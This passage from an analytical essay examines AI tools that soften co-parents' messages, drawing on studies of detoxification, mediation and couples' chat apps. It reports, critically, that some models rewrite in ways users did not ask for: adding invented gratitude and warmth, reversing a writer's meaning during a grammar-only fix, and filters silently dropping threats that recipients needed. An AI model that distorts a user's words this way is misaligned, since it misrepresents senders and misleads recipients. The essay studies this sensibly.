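- Insult cut: "You were 40 minutes late again. He was in tears by the time you got here. If it happens once more, I'll call my lawyer."
- Repeated lateness and crying cut: "You were 40 minutes late today. If it happens again, I'll call my lawyer."
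- Legal warning cut: "You were 40 minutes late again, and he was in tears by the time you got here. Please be on time from now on."
- Thanks and warmth added: "Hi Dan, thanks for picking him up today, and for trying so hard to be on time. It would be lovely if we could aim for five next week. Have a great weekend!"

| Version | Keeps | Loses | Invents | Does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult cut | All the facts; the warning | Ruth's opinion of Dan; some of her anger | Nothing | Hardly at all |
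| Repeated lateness and crying cut | The 40 minutes; the warning | The pattern; the boy's distress; Ruth's opinion | Nothing | Dan, perhaps, about his son; an outsider, about Ruth |
| Legal warning cut | All the facts | The warning; Ruth's opinion | An explicit request, which she would endorse | Yes, if she still plans to call the lawyer |
| Thanks and warmth added | The five o'clock pick-up | The lateness; the crying; the warning; Ruth's opinion | Gratitude; a belief that Dan tried; a relaxed view of punctuality | Yes |

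Cutting only the insult does little harm, because Dan can still tell from the mention of a lawyer that Ruth isn't pleased with him. But he doesn't learn that she thinks he is indifferent to his son, and researchers on "detoxification" (software that rewrites abusive text) disagree about whether this counts as a loss of meaning. *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) treats toxicity as a matter of style, and lists facts, intent and requests among the content that a rewrite should leave intact. *AraDetox* (2026), which describes a collection of Arabic rewrites, argues that insults often carry criticism and emotion. In one of its examples, "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes a reply that the other person is the one behaving unacceptably, which keeps the criticism without the insult.

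Ruth's message could likewise become "I'm very angry about this," which would tell Dan how she feels without claiming to know what he feels. But an AI may not offer that version. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) counts anger and dissatisfaction as part of a writer's meaning, and reports that many language models rewrite politely whatever the original tone.

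The version without the repeated lateness and the crying makes Ruth look worse, because she seems to be threatening legal action over a single late pick-up. Dan knows how often he has been late, so he has little excuse for reading it that way, but a new partner or a lawyer might. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a health official says that confirmed Covid cases are falling and carefully explains that this is due to a shortage of tests. Someone cuts the explanation from the interview, and the clip misleads people despite the official's care. The softened version also leaves Dan without useful information, because if the boy had dried his eyes before the door opened, his father would have no reason to talk to him about it in the car.

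Whether the version without the legal warning is honest depends on Ruth's plans. If she really will call a lawyer next time, Dan may conclude that another late arrival would bring only another message, and the lawyer's letter will shock him. If she was bluffing or has since changed her mind, this version represents her better than the draft did. The AI can't determine which is true without checking with her. It may not treat the warning as something to keep, either. The prompt printed in *Text Detoxification* (2025) includes instructions to remove or neutralise threats and intimidation and to preserve the original meaning, but a model could hardly do both with Ruth's last sentence.

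The warm version has more problems than the others. Ruth believes that Dan made no effort to be on time, but "thanks for trying so hard" implies that he did. Thanking someone isn't making a statement, so she wouldn't be lying on the usual definition, but she would be dishonest on Barber's, because the phrase expresses something she believes to be untrue. "Have a great weekend!" is harmless by comparison, since Dan has read it at the end of many messages and won't take it as a sign of affection.

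There is some evidence that models add material like this unasked. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three language models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. When asked for a general revision, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words than the students had, although they used more negative words too. Students who revised their own essays usually changed such measures by less than 5%. Essays differ from messages to a former partner, but a parent who asks an app for a "considerate" tone invites more warmth than a request for a general revision does.

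Software can also tone down a text without adding much. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) compared a moderate setting with a stronger one that added supplementary text. An automated check classified the rewrite as following from the original in 95.1% of cases on the moderate setting but only 27.8% on the stronger one. Contradictions were rare on both, at 1.9% and 3.6%. These results are encouraging for modest edits, but the check is better at catching additions than omissions. For example, "You were 40 minutes late today" follows from Ruth's draft even though it leaves out the rest of what she wrote.

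### The nine o'clock drop-off

Sol Kennedy, the founder of BestInterest, gives an example of a filter softening incoming messages. In *Dreading Their Next Message?*, an episode of the podcast Breaking Free from Narcissistic Abuse, he imagines telling the other parent to drop off the children at nine and threatening to go to court otherwise. The filter delivers "I expect you to drop them off at 9:00 AM." Kennedy says it leaves out the rest "because you don't really need to know it".

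The rewrite keeps the time and, more or less, the demand. "I need you to" has become "I expect you to", which could pass for a reminder of something both parents had already agreed. The rewrite drops the warning. Kennedy is right that the recipient doesn't need it if they were always going to be there at nine. But if the car won't start and half past nine looks more likely, the threat of court may be the most useful thing in the message. A parent who knew about it might ring ahead, get the other's agreement to the delay in writing, or ask a neighbour to drive.

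Kennedy's claim works better with an example he gave in *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace*, an interview on Karen Covy's podcast. The sender reminds the other parent about a three o'clock pick-up from soccer, "because you are always late". The recipient sees only a request to pick up the children from soccer at three. The original message contained no warning, so the filter removed only an accusation that the recipient has surely heard before.

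These two results also differ in whose voice they use. Kennedy told Covy that by default the app rewrites messages in "mediator voice", which reports what the sender wants in the third person. A reader is unlikely to mistake "Sol would like you to..." for a quotation, but "I expect you to..." looks like the sender's own sentence, though the sender never wrote it. Even the third-person version isn't quite a mediator's voice, since a human mediator would normally have duties to both parents and this filter serves only one.

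The recipient knows that the short version is incomplete because BestInterest includes a note that there is more to read. If they choose to leave the rest until later, the app is withholding it with their agreement. But the note, as Kennedy describes it, doesn't indicate what kind of content is missing. Someone who has opened twenty originals and found twenty insults will reasonably guess that the next one contains another. If it contains a threat of court instead, the omission has misled them rather than just left them uninformed, a distinction Ellin draws. A note reading "The full message mentions court" would prevent this and would upset the recipient less than the threat itself.

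The app has another safeguard, but it mainly concerns timing. Kennedy told Covy that the AI delivers anything urgent immediately, even to users who have limited how often the app notifies them. He said various things could count as urgent but didn't mention threats of court.

### When the sender doesn't know about the filter

BestInterest's Solo Mode hides the filter from the sender. "They'll never know," Kennedy told Covy. "Unless you let them know." Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, describe a similar arrangement between romantic partners, which they call a covert triad. An AI takes part in the relationship, but only one partner knows about it.

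Wang and Luppi count AI as the third party in a triad when it interprets the other person, weighs the situation and suggests what to say. They still consider software that corrects spelling an instrument. BestInterest would probably qualify as a third party. Besides rewriting messages, it can add notes that a request conflicts with the parenting plan or with something the sender wrote earlier. These notes may be useful and correct, but the sender has no chance to dispute them.

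The recipient of a filtered message chose the filter, so the person most likely to be mistaken is now the sender. In the nine o'clock example, the sender believes that the other parent has read a clear warning. The other parent, having read only an expectation, arrives at 9.30. The sender goes to court thinking the threat was ignored, while the other parent thinks the sender is going to court over nothing. Neither has lied, and opening the original message in the app would have prevented the misunderstanding.

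A parent can use the filter without being dishonest. Nobody has to read every insult from a former partner, and people asked friends to look at upsetting letters long before AI existed. Kennedy recommends Solo Mode particularly for domestic abuse, where a parent may have good reasons not to disclose that they use it. But a recipient who replies "I've read your message" after reading only the filtered version misleads the sender, as Mary did when she talked about Valentino's illness. The reply is true of the text on the screen, but it leads the sender to believe that the recipient read the warning. Replying "I'll be there at nine" avoids the problem, because the recipient claims nothing about what they have read.

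### Does approving a rewrite make it honest?

Rewrite suggestions don't have this problem, because the sender sees the new text first. Kennedy told Covy that even BestInterest would never force parents to say something they don't mean in their own messages. If Ruth reads a calmer version of her draft and taps Send, it is fair to ask what objection remains.

People often delete angry sentences before sending a message, and nobody thinks this deceives the recipient. Ruth hasn't told Dan anything until she sends the message, so there is no special reason to treat her first draft as the real one. The draft may even reflect her views less accurately than the softened version. On Friday evening, with a crying child in the hall, she thinks Dan doesn't care. By Sunday she may think that he cares a good deal but can't manage his time. A message without the accusation would then express her settled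 view rather than Friday's mood.

On this argument, it also matters little that an AI chose the words. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated three roles that a speaker usually combines. According to the reference site EMCA Wiki, the animator speaks the words, the author selects them, and the principal is the person whose beliefs or sentiments they express. A head of state can deliver a speech that someone else wrote and still answer for what it promises. Ruth likewise becomes the principal of a rewrite when she approves it, even if the AI was its author.

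People who use AI for personal messages often reason this way. Wang and Luppi collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI use between romantic partners. They chose the material for its variety, and it probably over-represents secret or disputed use, so it can't show how common any attitude is. But many users described the AI as a translator. One wrote that the feeling was already there and they only needed help putting it into words that wouldn't make things worse. Wang and Luppi call the work these users handed to the AI "articulation labor", and note that people have long relied on friends and greeting cards for some of it.

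This is a good defence of an apology by someone who is truly sorry. It fits Ruth less well, because the app is offering her words for a calm she doesn't feel. If the new message only leaves out her anger, she can send it honestly, as people do at work every day. But if it thanks Dan for his efforts, the AI is expressing gratitude she doesn't feel. Approving the thanks doesn't make them true, and it makes matters worse in one respect, because once she taps Send, the software's mistake becomes something false that Ruth has told Dan.

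The argument also depends on parents reading what they approve. OurFamilyWizard tells them to on its help page, but on its product page it promises that Writing Assistant "takes over that mental load" of repeatedly rewriting the same sentence. Rewriting is tiresome, but it is also how a person works out what they mean. A tired parent who has been told that the tool never deletes important details has good reason to glance at the result and send it.

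Some mistakes are easy to miss at a glance. In one essay that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, a student argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason but left the conclusion unchanged. The researchers used small models from 2025, and better ones should make fewer such mistakes, but companies that don't name their models may also be using small ones.

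Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, just over half of them with access to a language model. Those who relied on it heavily said the result was less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Still, people can be satisfied with a text that doesn't sound like them, so tapping Send on a rewritten message may show only that the sender is satisfied with it.

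People can do better when they set out to revise. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their own style and reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. This shows that people do catch errors, and that the drafts contained many. But editing was the participants' task, and Ruth may miss more because she is also trying to get a child out of the door and end a quarrel.

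Not everyone who approves an AI text feels that it is theirs. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that people felt less like the author of an email as they used more AI suggestions, and that users felt less accountable when communication failed and blamed the AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites Draxler and colleagues' finding that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. Ruth is still responsible for what she sends. If she approves "Yes, you can have him on Sunday", Dan is entitled to turn up on Sunday, even if she hardly felt she had written the message.

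Saul's idea of negligence helps Ruth judge how carefully to read. A negligent falsehood is a false claim made without enough care to check it, and how much care is enough depends on who is speaking and to whom. A public health official who repeats a rumour at a press conference is negligent, while a bartender who passes it on to a friend may not be. Like the official, Ruth should take particular care when she writes about medicine, pick-up times or lawyers, because Dan will act on what she tells him. She needs less care with "Have a great weekend!"

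A parent is less free to reject a softened message when she expects a judge to read it. Custody X Change, a custody-planning service with its own messaging, warns parents when they type negative words. If they send the words anyway, the service prints them in bold in any message report either parent creates. BestInterest promises to make outgoing messages "court-ready". A parent in Ruth's position might accept the version without the legal warning because a threat would look bad in bold type, even though she intends to call her lawyer. Her approval would then show how she wants to appear to the court, but it would be poor evidence of what she means to tell Dan.

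Philosophers who write about lying call an extreme form of this a bogus disclosure. For example, two criminals who know that the FBI is listening to their phone call might discuss a fake meeting to mislead the agents. Ruth is doing something less elaborate, and lawyers were telling their clients to sound reasonable long before AI could do it for them. But an app makes it easy to write every message for someone other than the person it is addressed to, and Dan may miss a warning he needed as a result.

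Ruth's approval makes her responsible for the message, and it is a good reason to ignore an insult she decided not to send. But it can't show that she believes what she approved, or that Dan has the information he needs.

### A test for softened messages

Imagine that Dan rings Ruth on Sunday, when both of them are calm, and reads her message back to her. They then compare it with what she knew and intended when she sent it. Two questions are enough to judge the softening:

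1. Is there anything in the message about which Ruth would have to say, "I didn't mean that"?
2. Is there anything missing about which Dan could fairly say, "You should have told me"?

A softened message misrepresents its sender when it contains something the sender would disown on calm reflection, or when it omits something the recipient needs for a decision, without any sign that it is missing. The message is judged against what the sender knows, wants and plans, not against the first draft, which may itself have been unfair.

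Ruth would have to say she didn't mean "thanks for trying so hard". Dan could fairly complain that nobody had told him about the lawyer or the tears, but he would have little reason to complain that she had kept "You don't care about him" to herself. That would change if he was about to decide something that depended on how she felt, such as whether to propose a holiday for all three of them.

Under this test, whether Ruth should tell Dan that an AI chose her words depends on the message. If it is about a dentist's appointment, it makes no difference to him whether she or an AI wrote "Thursday at 3.30". If it is an apology, and he is using it to decide whether to drop a complaint against her, he may be relying on the belief that she chose the words herself. He could then fairly say that she should have told him she didn't.

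With an incoming filter, the sender never approved the edit and so isn't to blame for what it removed. Suppose the recipient of the nine o'clock message calls and reads out "I expect you to drop them off at 9:00 AM." The sender can answer, "That isn't what I wrote. I told you I'd go to court." Since the sender did give the warning, the recipient's complaint is against the app that left it out, and perhaps against their own decision to let the app filter their messages.

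## Does softening messages reduce conflict?

In experiments with couples and with strangers discussing politics, AI suggestions have made conversations more pleasant. There is much less evidence that they help people settle disputes, and the research on separated parents is too limited to tell whether tone tools help them at all.

A message can become politer without reducing conflict between the parents or improving their child's life. Suppose Ruth accepts a calmer version of her message about Dan's late pick-ups. The conflict has eased only if Dan replies without an insult, they agree on Friday pick-ups, or the next handover passes without a row. Their son is better off only if some of this affects him. A company can score the wording of a message in seconds, but it would have to follow the family for months to learn whether the conflict had eased or the child had benefited.

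### Evidence from separated parents

The best-known figures come from OurFamilyWizard's trial, in which over 10,000 messages were rewritten and 90% of testers found the suggestions helpful. *AI with Intention* (2025), the company's article about how it develops its tools, gives these figures shortly before a list of benefits that includes messages "less likely to trigger conflict". The article contains no measurement of conflict before or after the trial.

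The number of rewritten messages shows that parents used the tool, and the 90% figure shows that the testers liked it. But the testers had volunteered, and parents who disliked the tool may have stopped using it before anyone asked their opinion. A parent might also call a suggestion helpful because it saved ten minutes or would look good in court. Nothing in the article indicates that the company asked the recipients, who would know better than the senders whether the new wording had made them less angry.

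The company could learn more from a randomized trial, since it stores both sides of each conversation. It could offer the rewriting tool to a random half of the parents who want it, ask the rest to wait three months, and compare the replies the two groups receive. If the co-parents of those offered the tool sent fewer insults, that would be good evidence that the tool affects people who have not used it.

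Independent researchers haven't filled the gap. *Popular post-separation parenting smartphone apps* (Smyth, Payne and colleagues, 2023) reported the full results of the role-plays in which thirty family mediators tried nine apps. The role-plays ran from March to May 2022, about three years before OurFamilyWizard added AI rewriting. Only three of the apps (OurFamilyWizard, Divvito and Peaceful Parent) had a language filter or tone monitor.

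The script should have tested those three apps thoroughly. One mediator played a parent who had just heard from a mutual friend that their former partner was seeing someone new, and both mediators in the pair had instructions to use offensive language to see how the app responded. But the published messaging scores measure only how easy it was to send a message. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median was 6 for OurFamilyWizard, 9 for Peaceful Parent and 10 for Divvito. Even a score for the tone monitors would have revealed little about conflict, because people who are swearing on instruction have no reason to stop when an app prompts them to.

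Smyth and colleagues used mediators partly because they thought it would be unethical to test the apps on separated parents when no studies had shown that the apps worked. This precaution was reasonable, but judges were already ordering parents to use these apps, sometimes with no end date, while researchers hesitated to let volunteers try them for ninety minutes. Smyth and colleagues objected to such orders too, because nobody had shown that the apps were effective or safe.

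The British government paid for *Reducing Parental Conflict Challenge Fund* (Corrigan, Newman and colleagues, 2025), the final report on a programme that gave eight organisations a total of over £2.8 million. One of the projects was Relate's set of chatbots, which included the Sounding-board bot, a tool that rewords drafts. When Relate announced the bots, Jude Gordon, who worked on them, said of Sounding-board that "it can stop arguments between co-parents before they even happen".

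Relate's Sounding-board bot received 577 visits during the project. Nobody knows how many of those visits led someone to enter a draft, send the result or avoid an argument, because Relate's data protection rules prevent it from reading the chats. Relate took no measurements before and after use, and it had no external evaluation. It collected 65 responses to a feedback form covering all its tools, and 62% said they felt much better after using the chatbot. If all 65 answered that question, this is about forty people, and some of them may never have opened the Sounding-board bot. Feeling better is a real benefit to a stressed parent, but a parent could also feel better after writing a message and deciding not to send it.

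Relate's difficulties were partly bad luck. The charity went into administration towards the end of the project and lost its project lead just as more people were starting to use the bots. Good feedback on the Sounding-board bot made Relate want to develop it further, and Family Action, the charity that took over Relate, agreed to keep paying for it.

The same fund supported a much fuller evaluation of Separating Better, a different kind of app made by the charity OnePlusOne. It offers a parenting plan, a budget planner, and videos that show an argument going badly and then going well. According to OnePlusOne's *App helps parents to have a smoother separation* (2025), an evaluation with data from over 1,000 users found that they became better at resolving conflict and cooperating with the other parent. The charity's summary mentions no comparison group, and Corrigan and colleagues describe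 the improvement in parents' communication scores as only slight. Neither account mentions the app rewriting messages, so the result can't be applied directly to tone tools. Still, the slight improvement suggests modest expectations for such tools, since these parents had sought help and had good advice available on their phones.

None of these projects randomly assigned separated parents to use a tone tool or go without one, so even a large comparison could mislead. Smyth and colleagues summarise a 2012 study in which Ganong and colleagues interviewed 49 divorced parents about phones, texts and email. Parents who got on well used the technology to make arrangements easier, while parents in conflict used it to withhold information or influence what the other parent did. If cooperative parents are also more likely to choose a tone tool, its users will send calmer messages than other parents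 even if the tool has no effect. If judges mostly order hostile parents to use an app, the app will appear to cause hostility.

### Couples who argued by text

The experiment with the tool most like a co-parenting tone-checker involved couples who were still together. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat app that checks each message for verbal aggression before delivering it. If the AI finds any, the app holds the message and shows the sender a pop-up. The sender can edit the message or send the original, much as a parent can with AppClose's Co-Parent Assist.

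The suggestions follow Nonviolent Communication, a method from the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg. People using it describe what happened without judging it, say how they feel, explain what they need, and make a specific request. Ruth might write to Dan that he arrived at 5.40, that she was upset because their son needs to know when his father is coming, and that she would like him to text if he is going to be late. She would not tell him that he doesn't care about their son.

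Chan and colleagues recruited couples who often argued aggressively by text. Each couple discussed a real disagreement for up to sixteen minutes in each of four conditions, with a day's break between sessions. The order of the conditions varied from couple to couple. After each session, participants rated how it had gone on seven-point scales. The table gives the median ratings of the 31 people in the final sample.

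| Condition | What the sender got | Behaviour and interaction | Thoughts and feelings | Relationship | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | An ordinary chat | 5.00 | 5.17 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Basic Reminder | A pop-up reading "Verbal aggression detected" | 5.29 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Neutral Guide | A pop-up with suggested wording, plus an optional analysis of the chat, both in a plain tone | 5.71 | 5.83 | 5.67 | 5 |
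| Empathetic Guide | The same help in a friendly tone, with points and a thumbs-up for revising a message | 5.71 | 6.00 | 5.67 | 5 |

Both guides did significantly better than the ordinary chat on behaviour (verbal aggression and communication skills) and on the state of the relationship. Only the Empathetic Guide did better on thoughts and feelings, which included understanding the partner's point of view. These results are encouraging, given that the software only commented on messages.

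The median effectiveness rating was 5 out of 7 in every condition, yet Chan and colleagues found a significant difference. Two conditions can have the same median, or middle rating, even if one received more sixes and fewer threes. The test they used compares how each person ranked the four conditions, and the Empathetic Guide ranked higher than no intervention. Still, 5 is a surprisingly high rating for an ordinary chat. Perhaps the participants were generous raters, or perhaps it helps a couple to spend sixteen minutes discussing one problem at an agreed time, with or without AI.

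All of these outcomes are the participants' own judgments. Nobody counted the insults in the conversations, and the participants could see which version they were using. In the Empathetic Guide, the app also awarded them points for good behaviour, which may have led them to rate their own behaviour more favourably. Partners rated the same conversations, so the 31 participants provided less independent evidence than 31 unrelated people would have.

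The arguments were fairly mild. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded topics that either partner found too sensitive and chose ones that couples had rated as moderately upsetting and threatening, with an average of about 12 out of a possible 21. Fourteen people completed a second phase, in which couples could use the app for real conflicts over four weeks. They tried all three AI versions, but there was no comparison without AI, and they could take any argument elsewhere if it felt too private. Chan and colleagues therefore drew their statistics only from the first phase.

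In the second phase, 70% of participants voted the Empathetic Guide the most effective version. But in interviews, several said that in a real argument they were too worked up to read its warm and rather wordy advice, and that the plain version was easier to use. Ruth, typing next to a crying child, would have even less patience for long advice about Dan's unmet needs.

Separated parents differ from these couples in ways that probably make conflict harder to reduce. The participants were 24 years old on average, had been together for two or three years, and said they wanted to improve their relationships. They had agreed with their partners to use the app. Softening a message might give them a more pleasant evening together. Dan and Ruth don't have that incentive, and if they are in court over custody, each may benefit from the other's bad behaviour.

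### Is a pause enough?

Some tools only warn the sender, as the original ToneMeter did, while others also supply new wording. The couples' results seem to favour supplying wording. The Basic Reminder, which interrupted senders but offered no suggestion, did not differ significantly from an ordinary chat on any measure. Chan and colleagues conclude that interrupting people isn't enough and that they need guidance on what to say next.

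This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The Neutral Guide beat the ordinary chat on behaviour but didn't significantly beat the Basic Reminder. Only the Empathetic Guide did that, and it differed from the reminder in its suggested wording, friendly tone, analysis of the conversation and points system, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. The reminder's median for behaviour was also slightly higher than the ordinary chat's, and with so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit from it.

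Participants gave the pause much of the credit. One recalled that a pop-up stopped the impulse to send a very aggressive message. Others said they hadn't realised how harsh their words would sound until the app flagged them. A prompt alone also had some effect in a much larger field experiment on Twitter, which Katsaros and colleagues described in 2022. People prompted to reconsider an offensive post later wrote slightly fewer offensive posts than people who weren't prompted. Most people on Twitter are arguing with strangers, though, and can walk away, which is harder for co-parents who still have to arrange their children's care.

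The couples' experiment doesn't provide evidence for one-tap rewriting either. The researchers deliberately left out a button that would replace the draft, so participants had to type any changes themselves. Many borrowed a phrase or an idea and put the rest in their own words. OurFamilyWizard's Writing Assistant can replace the whole draft, which is quicker but involves the sender less.

The extra work may matter. Someone who has to retype a sentence must think about why the app flagged it, and several participants said they had become more careful with their words in daily life. One contrasted this with relationship tips on social media, which they could follow for a day or two before slipping back. If the benefit comes from this practice, a parent who taps "apply" on every message may send politer messages for years without getting better at writing them. But a tired parent may use a one-tap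 tool when they would have ignored one that took more effort.

Finding out whether softening messages reduces conflict would require an experiment with at least three groups of parents, each using a different version of the tool. One version would flag the draft, another would suggest wording that the parent must retype, and a third would replace the draft with one tap. The researchers could then remove the tool after a few months and see which parents' messages stayed calm. If the improvement disappeared with the tool, it might still be worth having, but parents would have to keep paying for the tool.

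### Suggestions in political arguments

Experiments on political discussion are further from family life, but some usefully measure the effects on people other than the sender. In a 2023 experiment, Argyle and colleagues used a language model to suggest new phrasings to people discussing politics in pairs. The suggestions restated what the other person had said, acknowledged their view or made the message more polite. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports that the partners rated the conversations more highly and showed more "democratic reciprocity", roughly respect for opponents' right to argue their case. The suggestions did not systematically change anyone's position on policy.

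This last result was reassuring for political debate, where a writing assistant shouldn't quietly change voters' minds. It is less helpful to parents who disagree about where their son will spend Easter. They might have a much more pleasant conversation and still not agree.

Huq and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 711 people in the United States. Participants discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four, for four rounds of three minutes each, and could switch groups. Some had no AI help, some saw suggested messages that developed their own point of view, and some saw suggestions that also took the rest of the group's views into account.

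People usually drift towards those who agree with them. AI suggestions centred on the writer's own opinion left this sorting largely unchanged, but groups became more mixed when the suggestions also took others' views into account. Their discussions became more positive as well, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions. In another experiment, the researchers told people to take others' views into account without AI help, but this had no detectable effect on the sorting.

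Lawyers and mediators have long given separated parents plain instructions of this kind, so the result somewhat supports putting help in the message box instead.

The difference between the two kinds of AI help also matters here, because co-parenting apps start from the sender's draft. A tool that considered both parents might suggest that Ruth write, "I know Fridays are difficult for you after work. Would 5.30 be easier?" Dan would probably like this better than a politely worded complaint. But Ruth may not think that Fridays are difficult for him, and she hasn't agreed to 5.30. The suggestions most likely to improve a conversation may therefore be the ones that add the most to what the sender meant, which makes the message less honest if the sender approves them without much thought.

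There is little reason to expect effects of the same size between parents, because the participants in this experiment were anonymous, had no history with each other and talked for only twelve minutes. They were free to leave, so staying in a group with people they disagreed with counted as a success. Ruth and Dan can't leave, and they need a way of disagreeing that they can keep up until their son is grown.

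### Calmer disputes that still end in deadlock

Softer language seems likely to help people settle disputes because people tend to answer anger with anger. Each angry reply makes the next more likely, until both sides care more about winning than about the original problem. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) cites an analysis of online disputes in which Brett and colleagues found that resolution was less likely when one person attacked the other's dignity. The insults may have prevented agreement, but people may also insult each other more when agreement looks hopeless.

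Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI mediator could break this pattern. They asked 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, who wanted it for a sick nephew, claimed to have received the wrong jersey, while the seller insisted the buyer had misread the listing. Each had already posted a bad review of the other. The two had to negotiate the refund, the reviews and who should apologise, and either could walk away.

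An AI played the buyer in every dispute. The sellers negotiated without a mediator, with an AI mediator, or with another participant as an untrained mediator. The mediators read the conversation and could add a message of their own after each turn, for example to calm things down or propose a compromise, but they didn't rewrite anyone's messages.

The AI mediator did make the sellers calmer. A separate AI model scored the emotions in their messages from 0 to 1, and the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. The score did not fall significantly with human mediators. For comparison, Hale and Gratch had the AI mediator mark where it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes, and the score did not fall significantly after those points either. The scores are only a rough guide, since they agreed moderately well with human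 readers' judgments of anger but hardly at all with their judgments of fear or sadness.

Of the disputes with an AI mediator, 47% ended in a walk-out, compared with 54% of those without a mediator and 58% of those with a human one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance in an experiment of this size. A larger experiment might show that the AI mediator prevents some deadlocks, but in this one people became measurably calmer without any detectable change in whether they settled their dispute.

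Unlike any tone tool, the AI mediator could also see which issues mattered most to each side, and it used this to suggest trades, such as returning the jersey for a full refund if the buyer paid for shipping. It suggested such trades at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, so that there was more to trade, sellers got better results with the AI mediator than with a human one.

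Writing Assistant can soften Ruth's complaint about Fridays, but it isn't meant to suggest that Dan pick up their son an hour later and keep him longer on Sunday. If the dispute continues because neither parent has thought of that arrangement, calmer wording may help only by keeping them talking until one of them does.

Trained mediators don't always try to remove anger, either. Hale and Gratch mention a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most professional mediators said they encouraged people to express their emotions freely. What makes someone angry often shows what they care about. Ruth's draft mentions that her son was in tears, and a mediator might infer from her anger about it that she minds his disappointment far more than the forty minutes. The mediator could then suggest that Dan call the boy whenever he is running late. If a tone tool has reduced the message to a polite reminder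 about punctuality, Dan and any mediator who reads it have less information about what matters to Ruth.

The jersey dispute was very different from a custody case. The sellers were paid a few dollars to play a role, the other party was a machine, and everyone could forget the dispute afterwards. The human mediators were beginners, so the results don't show that AI is better than a professional mediator.

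### What politer messages leave unresolved

People who work with separated parents describe causes of conflict that have little to do with wording. Herefordshire Vennture, a charity in the British government's programme, sent mentors to families' homes. According to Corrigan and colleagues, its staff found that conflict often grew worse when one parent had a new partner, because the other feared being replaced. Conflict was also high while cases went through court, and a court agreement didn't end it. Some parents worried that if they stopped fighting, people would think they didn't care about their children.

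Parents also told the same staff that solicitors' letters often used inflammatory language, which made things worse. This supports tone-checking, because if a stranger's words can inflame a dispute, calmer words should sometimes prevent that. But a parent who is afraid of losing a child will still be afraid after reading a polite letter that asks for sole custody.

One of the mediators in the Australian role-plays made a similar distinction. She was sceptical of apps in general but liked one that could limit how many messages arrived each day, because it reminded her of two clients from the day before. The mother wanted fewer messages from the father, while he thought they had a lot to discuss and wanted answers within a reasonable time. The mediator thought the app could protect the mother from feeling harassed but recognised that the parents would still have to agree on how quickly to reply.

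A tool can do even less when the other parent isn't taking part. Youth Engagement Solutions, another organisation in the British programme, taught parents communication skills, but the parents reported no improvement in communication with the other parent, mainly because many of their former partners were absent or uninterested.

Being the only one making an effort is also tiring. Before building their app, Chan and colleagues interviewed people who had tried to use communication techniques in arguments with a partner. One man said that holding back his anger just made him feel wronged, and he gave up because he saw no reward for it. A parent whose former partner keeps sending insults could easily give up for the same reason.

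AI might help with this, because accepting a suggestion takes less effort than writing a calm reply from scratch, so a parent may resent the work less. But it could also make the imbalance worse. If Ruth's app turns every complaint into a pleasant request, Dan may never notice that she is running out of patience. He might keep arriving late until one Friday she refuses to open the door, even though anyone scoring their messages would have seen months of steady improvement.

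To test a tone tool fairly, researchers would have to measure conflict outside the messages too. They could ask both parents how often they argued at handovers, how many disagreements they had settled, and whether they had gone back to court. The study would also need to run long enough to show whether parents had simply postponed their arguments or had them somewhere else.

### Do the children benefit?

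None of the experiments with AI suggestions measured effects on children. Softer messages would have to reduce conflict between the parents, and the reduced conflict would have to make a difference to the child, so some of the benefit is likely not to reach the child.

In the Utrecht meta-analysis, one standard deviation more conflict between parents was associated with only about 0.04 of a standard deviation more problems in children through a parent's hostility towards the child. If a tone tool reduced conflict by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for such a tool, the expected improvement through this route would be about 0.02 of a standard deviation. That is far too little for a parent or teacher to notice in one child.

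This calculation assumes that the correlations reflect cause and effect, and it covers only one way softer messages might help a child. A child might benefit more directly if a parent stopped tensing up whenever the phone buzzed, or if civil messages led to a schedule swap that let the child attend a friend's birthday party. Some families might also gain a lot even if most gained nothing. Still, the figures are a good reason to be cautious about any claim that an app improves children's mental health by changing how their parents write.

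Longer programmes suggest that reducing conflict can take weeks of sessions. The Race Equality Foundation, also part of the British programme, offered parents either thirteen weekly three-hour group sessions or a six-week online course with a one-hour session each week. Conflict between the parents fell after both, by a small but statistically significant amount. Parents also reported that the conflict affected their children less, but the change was statistically significant only for the online course. Herefordshire Vennture's mentoring had more striking results, with parents in 31 of 38 families reporting that their children were exposed to less conflict. But families that completed the mentoring had about 22 sessions on average, and the results exclude families that dropped out. A few seconds with a rewriting tool seem unlikely to achieve as much.

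Parents also often told the mentors in Herefordshire that the conflict couldn't be affecting the children because they never argued in front of them. They hadn't considered the atmosphere in the house afterwards, which a tone-checker can't measure. Ruth could send Dan a friendly message about next Friday, and her son would still hear her slamming the cupboard doors in the kitchen.

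## What happens when the recipient suspects that AI wrote the message?

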